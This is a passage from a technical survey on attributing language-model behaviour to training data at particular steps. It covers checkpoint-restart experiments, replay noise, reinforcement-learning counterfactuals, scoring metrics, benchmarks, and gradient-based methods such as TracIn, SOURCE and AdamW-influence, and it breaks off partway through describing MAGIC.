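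The simplest safeguard is to replay the control twice and not treat an effect as real if it is smaller than the difference between the replays. This is only a minimum, because two replays can land close together by chance and make the random variation look much smaller than it is. If replay results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, two of them will fall within half a point of each other 28 per cent of the time.

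Nadkarni and colleagues ran every condition, including the control, three to five times. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model answered school-level science questions, and the control replays averaged 78.0 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 4.9. Accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent when the researchers replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and to 70.0 per cent when they used a neural search to choose them instead. The first fall is convincing and the second is less so. The difference between the two search methods is no larger than the spread among identical runs.

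The researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint, so the original run scored 100 per cent by construction. A replay with unchanged data scored 78.0 per cent. Anyone who compared the altered branch with the original run would have blamed the missing documents for a 35-point fall, but 22 of those points were lost even with every document in place.

Both branches should also run on the same hardware and software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) states that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across GPU types or software versions. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a run that moved from one GPU model to another and back, and notes a numerical break at each move.

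Turning on a deterministic setting does not guarantee identical runs either. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), repeated runs of a language model still differed under PyTorch's deterministic mode because of a single routine for computing attention. Disabling that routine made the runs identical to the last bit. Those runs processed text without training the model, but the same kind of fault could affect a restart, and replaying the control would reveal it.

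A training run can be repeated exactly. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained one of their 86-million-parameter models twice with bit-identical results. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model whose training system is deterministic from end to end. It also cites work on running models, rather than training them, in which fixing the order of addition reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent.

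On a deterministic system, the two replays agree exactly, so any difference between the branches comes from the alteration. That difference may still be unrelated to the content of the altered text, because swapping one irrelevant web page for another also changes the next update and, through it, all the later ones. A few branches with irrelevant alterations of the same size would show how much the model changes when the content of the alteration doesn't matter.

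Noise can be very small over short stretches of training. In the last of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues' 100-step windows, removing different sets of blocks changed the loss by about 0.000006, which was about six times the precision of the measurement. Deng and colleagues also found that numerical noise was small compared with the other errors in attribution. Noise can be larger over a whole pretraining run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice from the same seed. After the same safety training, the two copies differed in which prompts got past their refusals almost as much as models from different seeds did.

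### The cost of long continuations

Testing a claim about the finished model requires running both branches to the end of training. When the window is early, each branch takes nearly as much compute as the original run, and the noise has the most time to grow.

Even short windows take a lot of compute for the largest models. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs. With a checkpoint every half hour, each hardware failure meant repeating an average of 4,096 GPU-hours of work, or a quarter of an hour on the whole cluster. A restart that covers the full half hour would take about 8,200 GPU-hours. Three controls and three altered branches would take about 49,000 GPU-hours in total, for a window of fewer than 512 steps.

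With small models, the overheads can take longer than the training. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues resumed their interrupted run, they spent 2.35 hours on preparation, mostly rebuilding the dataset, and 0.7 hours on the remaining 2,765 steps.

Testing several alterations in one branch saves compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten unrelated experiments into a single run of 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8 per cent of the data in total. One alteration could affect the outcome of another, so they checked for this beforehand with short continuations from a checkpoint and found the interactions negligible. The same approach should work for restarts, provided the alterations target largely unrelated behaviours.

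### Replaying the original steps or continuing on fresh data

Some experiments start from a checkpoint but don't repeat the original run. The four 100-step windows that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues studied in the arithmetic model began at saved checkpoints, but used text from a part of the corpus the original run had not yet reached. The batches held 512 blocks instead of 64, and the learning rate was constant at 0.0002, whereas in the original run it started at 0.0003 and declined steadily.

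The control and altered branches shared all these settings, so the comparisons within each window are sound. They show what a model restarted from the checkpoint would learn from this text under these settings, but not what the original model learned from its own batches after step 2,114, because no branch trained on those batches. The deletion experiment has the same limit. It shows that a model at that stage needs worked examples to keep improving on the test, which makes it plausible that the original run needed them too.

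A fresh continuation is weak evidence about the effect of a particular example in the original run, but better evidence about the effect of a kind of data. When the researchers gave the same blocks to smaller models and changed only the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated, though the broad pattern across families of data remained.

Fresh continuation is better than a replay for finding out at which stage a model learns most from a certain text. Researchers can train several checkpoints on that text with the same learning rate and the same number of steps. A replay can't keep the learning rate the same, because it follows the original schedule, which gave each stage a different rate.

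### When the model produces its own training data

Unlike the training runs discussed so far, reinforcement learning does not fix the later batches in advance, because the model trains on its own attempts. If it learns something different at step 100, it will make different attempts at step 101. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two experiments that are the same for a fixed dataset but differ in reinforcement learning. In a replay, the altered model trains on the attempts that the original model made. In the other experiment, training is unchanged up to the altered step, and the altered model then trains on its own attempts.

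Rege proves that the two can give answers with opposite signs, using a learner that chooses between two options, called arms. Let $p$ be its probability of choosing arm 1. When a choice of arm 1 earns a reward, the learner updates by

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\eta}{p}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When a choice of arm 0 earns a reward, the last term is $-\eta/(1-p)$ instead. Dividing by the probability of the choice makes up for the fact that the learner rarely tries an unlikely arm.

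Suppose $p$ starts at 0.25, and in round 1 the learner picks arm 1 and earns a reward. With a learning rate of about 0.27, $p$ rises to 0.50. Round 2 uses a learning rate of 2, and both arms always give a reward. Did the reward in round 1 make the learner more likely to choose arm 1 in the end?

| | Round 1 update kept | Round 1 update dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arm 1 going into round 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
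| Final probability if round 2 was arm 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Final probability if round 2 was arm 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Average when the learner chooses afresh | 0.50 | 0.27 |

If the recorded choices are replayed, dropping the round 1 update raises the final probability of arm 1, whichever arm was recorded in round 2. If the record shows arm 1, for instance, the altered learner had only a 0.25 chance of choosing it, so the rule moves its log-odds by 8 instead of 4. Replay therefore suggests that the reward in round 1 made arm 1 less likely. But a learner without that update would usually have picked arm 0 in round 2. When the learner makes its own choice in that round, dropping the update lowers the average final probability of arm 1 from 0.50 to 0.27, so the reward made arm 1 more likely.

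For small changes in the weight of one update, Rege writes the relation as

$$I_{\text{new data}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c)$$

Here $I$ is the influence of the update in each kind of experiment, $c$ ranges over everything that could happen after the update, $F(c)$ is the final measurement if $c$ happens, and $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the weight. In the example, the same split gives a rise of 0.011 from replay, averaged over the two possible records, and a fall of 0.244 from the change in how often the learner picks arm 1, which add up to the fall of 0.233.

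Saying that a model picked up a habit because of an attempt it made early in reinforcement learning usually means that it wouldn't have the habit without that attempt. Testing this requires the model to make new attempts, and much more computation. Two branches that sample new attempts will differ by chance even if nothing has been changed, so the experimenter has to average over many branches with the change and many without it.

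Rege shows that recorded data can stand in for new attempts if the learner affects later data only through its own choices, with known probabilities, and if the original learner could have made every choice that the altered one might make. Each recorded continuation is then weighted by the altered learner's probability of producing it divided by the original learner's. In the example, continuations with arm 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, and those with arm 0 get 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. Training on a fixed list of problems with a fixed automatic grader seems to fit these conditions, but training on conversations with people does not, because what they type next depends on the model's answers in ways that nobody has specified. Rege proves that in such cases even replays over every possible record can leave the answer undetermined.

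The two experiments give similar results when the learning rate is small. In the two-armed case, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the probabilities of the choices stay well away from 0 and 1. Language models train with small learning rates, but they often give a particular answer a probability very close to 0 or 1, so the guarantee may not extend to them.

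## Scoring predictions over training time, and the test sets available

A checkpoint restart measures what an alteration did to a model. To test an attribution method, researchers also need the method's prediction for the same alteration and a score for how well the prediction matches the measurement. A single prediction could match by luck, so they normally carry out many removals and compare the predicted effects with the measured ones.

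### Rank correlation

Most studies compare the lists with Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the numbers. Suppose a researcher removes four examples from the arithmetic model's training, one at a time. The method predicts that their effects on the test loss rank 1, 2, 3, 4 from smallest to largest, and retraining gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Writing $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of removal $i$, and $n$ for the number of removals, the score is

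$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders score −1. A score of 0.6 from four removals is weak evidence of a good prediction, since a random ordering scores at least that high 21 per cent of the time. For unrelated lists of $n$ removals, the score has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.30 for 12 removals and 0.15 for 48.

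Rank correlation measures only order, so a method can overstate every effect tenfold and still score 1. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used two gradient-based methods to predict the losses of a 410-million-parameter model learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The methods had almost the same rank correlation with the true final losses, 0.460 and 0.459, but the mean squared error over the whole run was 1.2 for one and 12.1 for the other. A rank score is enough for deciding which examples to inspect first, but it can't support a claim that the loss would have been 0.1 higher without them.

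### The linear datamodeling score

Removing a group of examples has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, a paper on compressing stored gradients so that attribution works on large models, describe the usual way of scoring group predictions, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
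2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on a test text.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and results across the subsets, and average it over test texts.

One set of ground truth took 500 training runs. There were 100 subsets, each containing half of the data, and five small GPT-2 models were trained on each subset to reduce noise.

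The sum in step 3 assumes that effects add up. If two examples teach the same fact, removing either one may do nothing while removing both does a lot, and no pair of fixed scores can express that. A few examples with large effects can also dominate the totals, so a method may get a high LDS even if its scores for most of the data are close to random. The standard version removes examples from the whole run, so it doesn't test when they had their effect. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues computed LDS inside windows of 100 steps, so their scores apply to particular stretches of training.

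Retraining the largest models on subsets takes too much compute, so Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. They took the training examples that a method ranked highest for a test text, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more probable the text became. On GPT-2, methods with a higher LDS mostly had a higher tail-patch score too. But the tail-patch score only measures the effect of one extra step at the end of training. An example that had a large effect at step 2,000 might have none on the finished model, and the reverse is also possible.

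### Pooling removals from different steps

The four removals above also show how a rank score goes wrong when it mixes steps. Suppose every removal raises the loss, and the model trained on A and B at a step with a low learning rate and on C and D at a step with a high one.

| Example | Learning rate | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 1 | 2 |
| B | Low | 2 | 1 |
| C | High | 3 | 4 |
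| D | High | 4 | 3 |

The pooled correlation is 0.6, even though the method puts both pairs in the wrong order and so has a correlation of −1 within each step. It correctly predicts only that removals at the high learning rate have larger effects, which is already clear from the learning-rate schedule. More steps make the pooled correlation more misleading. With ten steps and two removals at each, a method that gets every pair backwards can have a pooled correlation of 0.985.

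For this reason, a study should report the ranking within each step separately. Deng and colleagues do so for two small networks that classify handwritten digits. For the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, their main comparison instead pools 50 removed examples. The GPT-2 runs had only 16 or 32 steps in each pass through the data, so even if all 50 removals fell in the same pass, each step would have about two or three, too few to rank. The learning rate in those runs rose and then fell, so part of the pooled agreement may come from that schedule.

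Gradient size can produce the same illusion, as *Which Rollout Taught It That?* found with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. In the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some attempts earned a bonus for containing a particular nonsense word, and the attribution methods had to find those attempts. If $N$ attempts earned the bonus, a method's score was the share of them among its top $N$. The methods scored roughly 0.38 to 0.42, well above the chance score of about 0.09, but a control that ranked steps by gradient size, with no information about the nonsense word, scored 0.39 to 0.42.

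The control worked because a step changes the model only if some attempts at the same prompt earn more reward than others, and the bonus created such differences. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the bonus was active. Among early steps that had changed the model, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. None could have done much better, because the study computed one gradient per step, which gave every attempt in a step the same score.

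### Scoring the whole loss curve

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, proposed comparing entire loss curves. Their method predicts the loss on a test example after every step of a run, and they score it by the mean squared error over $T$ steps and a set $Z$ of test examples:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{|Z|\,T} \sum_{z \in Z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( L_t(z) - \hat{L}_t(z) \right)^2$$

Here $L_t(z)$ is the true loss on example $z$ after step $t$ and $\hat{L}_t(z)$ is the predicted loss. Unlike a rank score, this score depends on the size of the predicted losses, and a prediction must be accurate throughout the run to do well. It is still a poor measure of timing. Suppose the true loss drops from 2 to 1 at step 30 of 100. One method predicts the same sudden drop at step 60, and its mean squared error is 0.30. Another predicts a straight line from 2 down to 1, and its error is 0.12.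 The first prediction is more useful for finding out whether the model learned abruptly, despite its higher error.

Both methods predict the final loss exactly, so a score based only on the last step cannot distinguish them. Guu and colleagues also use a final-step score, for methods that predict the order of losses better than their size. It is a Spearman correlation that ranks test examples within one run, whereas LDS ranks removals. Some test examples are harder than others before training begins, and a method that copied the initial losses could do well if training changed those losses little. This may partly explain why, in Chai and colleagues' comparison, simple gradient methods scored 0.96 on translation with the 410-million-parameter model but about −0.07 on yes-or-no reading questions.

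A method can also predict the loss curve accurately and still get the effect of removing data wrong. In the arithmetic model's first window, the change in loss varied by about 0.00027 from one removal to another. A mean squared error of 0.001 would be excellent by the standards of this literature, but it corresponds to a typical error of 0.03, more than a hundred times that variation. Errors that are the same with and without the removed data would cancel, so the predicted difference could still be accurate. Testing this requires subtracting the control run's loss curve from the altered run's, doing the same for the predicted curves, and scoring the predicted difference against the actual one. The dates could then be compared directly, using the step at which each difference peaks.

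### The runs that exist

Chai and colleagues released GPTDynamics, a collection of more than 350 fine-tuning runs, to train a simulator of loss curves. It covers Pythia models of six sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and five tasks: inference between sentences, sentiment, reading comprehension, describing structured data in words, and translation. The researchers recorded the loss on the test examples at every step, and two standard measures of text quality for the last two tasks.

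In the single-task part of GPTDynamics, each of the 32 runs per task drew 128 examples from a pool of 200 and went through them three times, for 96 steps. A given example therefore appears in about 20 of the 32 runs. Its position varies with the random draw, but so do the other examples and their positions. GPTDynamics is good for learning to predict whole curves, but it has no pairs of runs designed to differ only in when the model trained on something.

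Li and colleagues ran a much more tightly controlled experiment on single removals. They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained a small GPT-2 once on all the sequences and once without each chosen sequence, for a total of $50 \times (1 + 50) = 2{,}550$ runs. Within a seed, all runs had the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that the batch that lost a sequence shrank from eight to seven. They then averaged each removal's effect over the 50 seeds.

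The method's predictions had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.397 with these effects, compared with 0.365 for the method it builds on. The published intervals for these figures don't overlap, but they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. A different set of 50 removed sequences might give a different gap.

The experiment doesn't vary when a sequence is removed, because a removed sequence is missing from all three passes through the data. But if each seed shuffles the data differently, the same sequence can fall early in a pass under one seed and late under another. Averaging over seeds discards this information about timing, though the individual results might show whether position mattered. Three exposures per run would make any such effect harder to detect.

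The retraining results released with *MathaMAGICal* come closer. They cover four 100-step windows of the arithmetic model's training, each with 48 removals and eight test problems, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that their predictions matched these results well. The windows cover different stages of training but have the same horizon, and all four branch from one parent run. Testing whether the *same* text has a different effect at different stages would require removing the same blocks in each window. The release lists the removed blocks, so anyone can check whether they overlap between windows.

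Deng and colleagues produced ground truth for a whole training run of small image classifiers in each of four settings. In each setting, they retrained the network once for each of 4,992 training examples, leaving out that example only at the step where the network used it. This gives a full set of effects at every step, which is ideal for ranking examples within a step. Averages over many examples can also show whether late examples matter more than early ones, but each individual example was tested at only one step.

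The experiments on the toy network of animals and plants, whose learning order is known, briefly remove the same object at many different times, but they test only a single short horizon. The same team's induction experiment is a small language-model counterpart, but it tested one kind of data rather than a ranking of many examples.

### Benchmarks for language models

No public benchmark seems to score attribution step by step over training on a language model at scale. Recent attribution benchmarks mostly test whether a method finds the right documents.

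*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on three jobs: choosing training data, finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones, and tracing facts to their sources. Because the data a model benefits from may change as it trains, the first job uses both an early and a later pretraining checkpoint. For each checkpoint, a method selects data for 200 further training steps, and the benchmark then scores the resulting model on ordinary tasks such as science questions. A good score shows that the selected data as a whole was useful at that stage, but it doesn't test the predicted effect of any part of that data.

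Jiao and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that retraining without individual examples takes too much compute and doesn't measure how useful a method is in practice. Guu and colleagues cite a further objection, that removing one example often changes almost nothing because others contain the same information. These arguments are reasonable when the goal is to choose data, but weaker when it is to establish what caused a behaviour, because a causal claim is about the effect of removing data. Redundancy between examples is a reason to remove larger groups.

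*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the source documents are known. It varies one property at a time: how many documents state each fact, how many facts there are, and whether other documents imitate the wording of the test question. TRAK, a well-known attribution method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each appeared in 50. The benchmark doesn't vary when in training the model sees each document, which would be a natural addition. *DataDignity* (2026) also uses fabricated articles. It trains nine language models on them for three passes and scores whether a method can trace an answer to its source.

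Software is less of an obstacle, because open-source attribution libraries exist, such as dattri and Bergson, which Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used to compute their scores. But there is no shared set of retrained models in which the removal happens at different points in training.

### What a time-resolved benchmark would need

A benchmark for predictions over training time has to remove the same data, in the same amount, at several points in training. If it removes different data early and late, a difference in effect may come from the data rather than the timing. This is awkward in a single pass through the data, because each text appears only once. The designer could place a copy of the text at each of four points and replace one copy per run with neutral text. The three remaining copies would partly make up for the missing one, so the effects would be smaller. Inserting a single copy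 at one of the four points avoids that, but it tests adding data instead of removing it.

Each altered run needs measurements at several points, for example 10, 100 and 1,000 steps after the removal and at the end of training. These distinguish an effect that is large after 10 steps but gone after 1,000 from one that lasts, and they require no extra training.

Repeated seeds serve two purposes. They show whether an effect holds beyond one run, and they make it possible to estimate the noise ceiling, the score that a perfect method would get given the noise in the retraining results. If true effects have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, noise in a single run has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and the benchmark averages $k$ seeds, then for ordinary correlation the ceiling is

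$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_n^2 / k}}$$

and for rank correlation it is usually similar. When the noise is three times as large as the effects, a perfect method scores only 0.32 against one seed, and 0.92 against an average of 50. A score of 0.3 would be nearly perfect in the first case and poor in the second. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from the data by checking how well the average over half of the seeds agrees with the average over the other half. They need to do this separately for each removal time and horizon, since noise can grow as a run continues. For a claim about one particular run, replays of that run take the place of new seeds.

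The scoring should then measure separately how well a method ranks different examples removed at the same time and how well it ranks different removal times for the same example. A claim about timing needs the second ability, which none of the usual scores measures. In both, a method should have to beat a simple rule that uses only the learning rate, the gradient size and the number of steps remaining.

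A first version need not take much compute. Li and colleagues' design already trains on every sequence three times. Leaving a sequence out of only the first, second or third pass would test three removal times while keeping the number of exposures at two. With 50 sequences and 50 seeds, that takes $50 \times (1 + 150) = 7{,}550$ runs, or about 12 billion training tokens in total for a model of 124 million parameters. The slightly larger arithmetic model used 3 billion tokens in its single run.

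## How gradient methods estimate the effect of data at a given step

A gradient method uses measurements from an ordinary training run to predict the effect of removing data, without actually removing it. The methods below all start with the change that an example made to the parameters when the model trained on it. They differ in how they treat the rest of training, which the product formula given earlier expresses as one factor $I - \eta_k H_k$ for each later step. These factors are too large to write out for a language model. The arithmetic model has 152 million parameters, so a single Hessian would have about 23 quadrillion entries.

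### TracIn

The simplest method, TracIn, leaves out the later factors. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starting with a model that trains on one example at a time. Each step changes the loss on a test problem, and TracIn attributes that change to the example used at that step. Over all the examples, these amounts add up to exactly the total fall in test loss over the run.

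With batches, the change in loss at a step doesn't show how much each member contributed. TracIn therefore estimates each example's share from the slopes of the two losses:

$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^{val})$$

The share is positive if a step that lowers the loss on the training example $z$ also lowers it on the test problem. (If the program averages the loss over the batch, the share is also divided by the batch size.)

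Calculating this at every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead, at steps $t_1$ to $t_k$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z^{val})$$

This version assumes that the model trains on every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, and that the learning rate is constant in between. That may be nearly true of a small classifier that makes hundreds of passes through its data. A language model that makes a single pass trains on most texts only once, but the formula adds a term for every checkpoint. For a worked example used at step 2,000, nearly all the terms would describe training on it at times when the model was training on other texts.

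Pruthi and colleagues also interpret each term as an estimate of what training on the example at that checkpoint would have done. Comparing the terms then shows when the example would have had the most immediate benefit. They regard ignoring the actual order of the data as an improvement, because another run would have a different order. This is reasonable for a claim about the training recipe but not for a claim about one run.

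Even with gradients from the exact step, TracIn estimates the test loss immediately after the update. In the one-parameter case with curvature 1, a gap of 0.1 shrank to 0.0005 over 50 later steps, but TracIn would still count the full 0.1. Pruthi and colleagues defend this choice by noting that removing one of several near-copies of a text may change nothing, while TracIn still credits each copy with the fall in loss it produced. That is a sensible way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the result of a restart without one of the copies.

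### SOURCE

SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, accounts for later training using averages. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients, curvature and learning rate as constant within each. It estimates the average gradients and curvature from a handful of checkpoints.

When all the factors in a segment are the same, their product has a simple form. Take a direction in which the loss has curvature $\sigma$, and a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. The share of an earlier displacement that survives the segment is about

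$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}$$

If an example belongs to the segment's own data, leaving it out for the whole segment displaces the parameters in that direction by its average gradient times

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. For an example from the first of two training stages, SOURCE multiplies the displacement from the first stage by the share that survives the second. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps in each stage, the results are as follows, leaving out the gradient and the $1/N$.

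| Curvature | Influence function | SOURCE, end of first stage | SOURCE, end of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

After 100 steps, training has nearly reached the minimum in the sharply curved direction, as the influence function assumes, so the two methods agree there at the end of the first stage. In the flat direction, 100 steps cover less than a tenth of the distance. The second stage then wipes out the displacement in the curved direction and leaves most of it in the flat one. (The table assumes the same curvature in both stages, but SOURCE estimates it separately for each.)

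This makes SOURCE well suited to models trained in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues tried it on classifiers trained first on digits rotated by several angles and then on digits at one other angle. They used it to estimate how images from the first stage affected the final model's predictions on digits at the second-stage angle.

SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over all the steps of a segment, so it can be used without knowing the step at which the model trained on that example. This helps when the data order is lost, but it also limits the method to one score per segment. Bae and colleagues used three equal segments and six checkpoints in most of their experiments. A third of the arithmetic model's run is about 30,500 steps, but the model went from solving none of the 200 test problems to solving 174 in about 3,000 steps. Testing a claim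 about steps 1,500 to 2,700 would require a separate segment for those steps, with checkpoints inside it.

Short segments also matter because the gradients and curvature may change quickly while a model is acquiring an ability, so the assumption that they stay constant within a segment is least accurate then. Using more segments reduces this error but takes more computation and memory.

SOURCE makes the curvature manageable with a structured approximation called EK-FAC, which never gives a negative curvature. This keeps the exponentials from growing without bound, but it also means SOURCE cannot represent cases where an early difference between two runs grows because the loss curves downward.

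### Data value embedding

Data value embedding, a method by Wang and colleagues, stores a separate vector for each step at which a training example is used. The vector estimates how the final parameters would have differed if training had skipped the example at that step. The example's score for that step is the dot product of this vector and the gradient of a test loss. Since the vectors don't depend on the test, researchers can compute them before choosing the test problems.

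The method needs a cheap substitute for the Hessian. If the model gives the correct token probability $f$, the loss is $-\log f$, and its Hessian is

$$g g^\top - \frac{1}{f} \nabla^2 f$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. Wang and colleagues drop the second term, an approximation they call generalised Gauss-Newton. The Hessian of a batch is then the sum of $g g^\top$ over its examples, so the gradients alone are enough. After training, the algorithm works through the saved gradients from the last step to the first:

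1. Start with a square matrix $M$ filled with zeros.
2. For each example in the current batch, store the vector $\eta\,(g - Mg)$.
3. For each of those examples, add its stored vector times $g^\top$ to $M$.
4. Move to the step before and repeat.

The matrix summarises how all later batches change a displacement of the parameters. Suppose a run with two parameters has only two steps, first on example A and then on example B, both with a learning rate of 0.1. A's gradient is $(2, 0)$, and the test loss has gradient $(1, 0)$ at the end of the run.

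If B's gradient is also $(2, 0)$, B's stored vector is $(0.2, 0)$ because nothing follows B. The matrix $M$ then has 0.4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. For A, $Mg$ is $(0.8, 0)$, so the stored vector is $0.1 \times (1.2, 0) = (0.12, 0)$ and A's score is 0.12, compared with 0.20 without B.

| Gradient of B | Stored vector of A | Score of A |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), same as A | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 |
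| (1.2, 1.6), partly similar | (0.171, −0.038) | 0.171 |
| (0, 2), unrelated | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 |
| (−2, 0), opposite | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 |

A later example that resembles A reduces A's score, and an unrelated one doesn't change it. Less intuitively, an example with exactly the opposite gradient (last row) reduces the score by the same amount as a copy of A, because $g g^\top$ is the same for $g$ and $-g$. The reduction depends on how strongly B constrains that direction, regardless of sign.

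This approximation also rules out negative curvature, so unless the learning rate is very high, later batches can shrink a displacement or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it. Wang and colleagues divided the average score of each batch by its learning rate for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The resulting scores were very high at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. The researchers attribute the rise to later texts replacing the effect of similar earlier ones. This is plausible, but part of the pattern is built into the approximation, which allows later training to weaken an example's effect but leaves out one way for the effect to grow.

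The stored vectors for the arithmetic model would take about 3.6 petabytes without compression. Wang and colleagues therefore compress the gradients with random projections, multiplying each gradient by fixed random matrices, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. They also treat each layer separately, which ignores interactions between layers. The stored vectors took 171 gigabytes for the Pythia model, which was trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a public corpus.

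The method requires the training program to save gradients during the run, so someone who has only the published checkpoints would have to repeat the run to use it.

Data value embedding has two advantages for questions about timing. First, it gives an example used in three passes a separate vector for each pass. Each vector gives a score for its pass, and the vectors add up to an estimate of the effect of leaving the example out of all three. Second, the algorithm can start its backward calculation from an intermediate checkpoint instead of the final model, so researchers can track how the score for a single use changes when measured at later checkpoints.

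### AdamW-influence

Data value embedding uses SGD as a stand-in for AdamW, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Deng and colleagues adapted the backward calculation to AdamW itself, which keeps two running averages for every parameter:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the whole batch. The optimizer moves each parameter by roughly $-\eta_t\, m_t / \sqrt{v_t}$. It also shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay.

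An SGD formula is wrong about when an example's gradient changes the parameters. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the gradient enters $m$ with weight 0.1 at its own step, and that weight falls by a tenth at each later step. After ten updates, only about 65 per cent of its total weight has reached the parameters. If the example is in the last batch of a run, only 10 per cent ever does, but an SGD formula counts all of it.

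The formula also gets the size of the push wrong. Suppose one parameter's gradients are usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, and an example contributes 0.1 to each gradient. SGD would move both parameters equally far in response, but AdamW divides each contribution by the usual size of that parameter's gradients, so it moves the second parameter about a hundred times as far as the first.

Omitting data from a step also changes $v$, which scales later updates. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the setting Deng and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B, this change takes about a thousand steps to fall to a third of its initial size.

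AdamW-influence tracks all three effects. It makes a tiny reduction in the weight of one example's gradient and follows the resulting changes in the parameters, in $m$ and in $v$. Writing these changes with dots, and $g^*$ for the example's gradient, the changes in the averages at the step of use are

$$\dot m = -(1-\beta_1)\, g^*, \qquad \dot v = -2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, g^*$$

with the multiplication carried out separately for each parameter. At every later step, the altered parameters change the batch gradient by $H_t \dot\theta_t$, and this change feeds into both averages:

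$$\dot m_t = \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(H_t \dot\theta_t - \dot m_{t-1}), \qquad \dot v_t = \dot v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(2 g_t\, H_t \dot\theta_t - \dot v_{t-1})$$

The altered averages then change the next update. Leaving out some small corrections, the parameters follow

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} - \dot\theta_t = -\eta_t \left( \lambda\, \dot\theta_t + \frac{\dot m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \frac{m_t\, \dot v_t}{2\, v_t^{3/2}} \right)$$

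where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The second term in the brackets is the change in the push, and the third is the change in its scaling.

Deng and colleagues run this calculation backwards from the end of training, as in data value embedding, and get a score for every use of every example. Because they track three quantities for each parameter instead of one, the matrix that summarises later training is three times as large, and the backward calculation takes about three times as much computation. The method still uses the Gauss-Newton approximation.

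Random projections don't work here, because they mix the parameters together while AdamW scales each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep only a random selection of the parameters. For language models, they repeat the calculation with ten different selections and average the scores.

The same equations can estimate an update's effect after a chosen number of steps. The score is close to a TracIn term adapted to AdamW when it is measured immediately after the update. Scores measured over longer horizons include more of how later training changes the update's effect.

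### MAGIC

All the methods so far approximate the Hessian or ignore it. *MAGIC* avoids this by working with one test measurement at a time. The product formula has a long chain of matrices between the test gradient and the example's gradient. Multiplying from the test side gives a vector at every step, and a program can calculate the product of a Hessian and a vector exactly without writing out the Hessian.

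The method gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final test loss. This derivative is the metagradient for the data weights. Let $s_t$ be the full training state at step $t$, including AdamW's moving averages.

1. Start with $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
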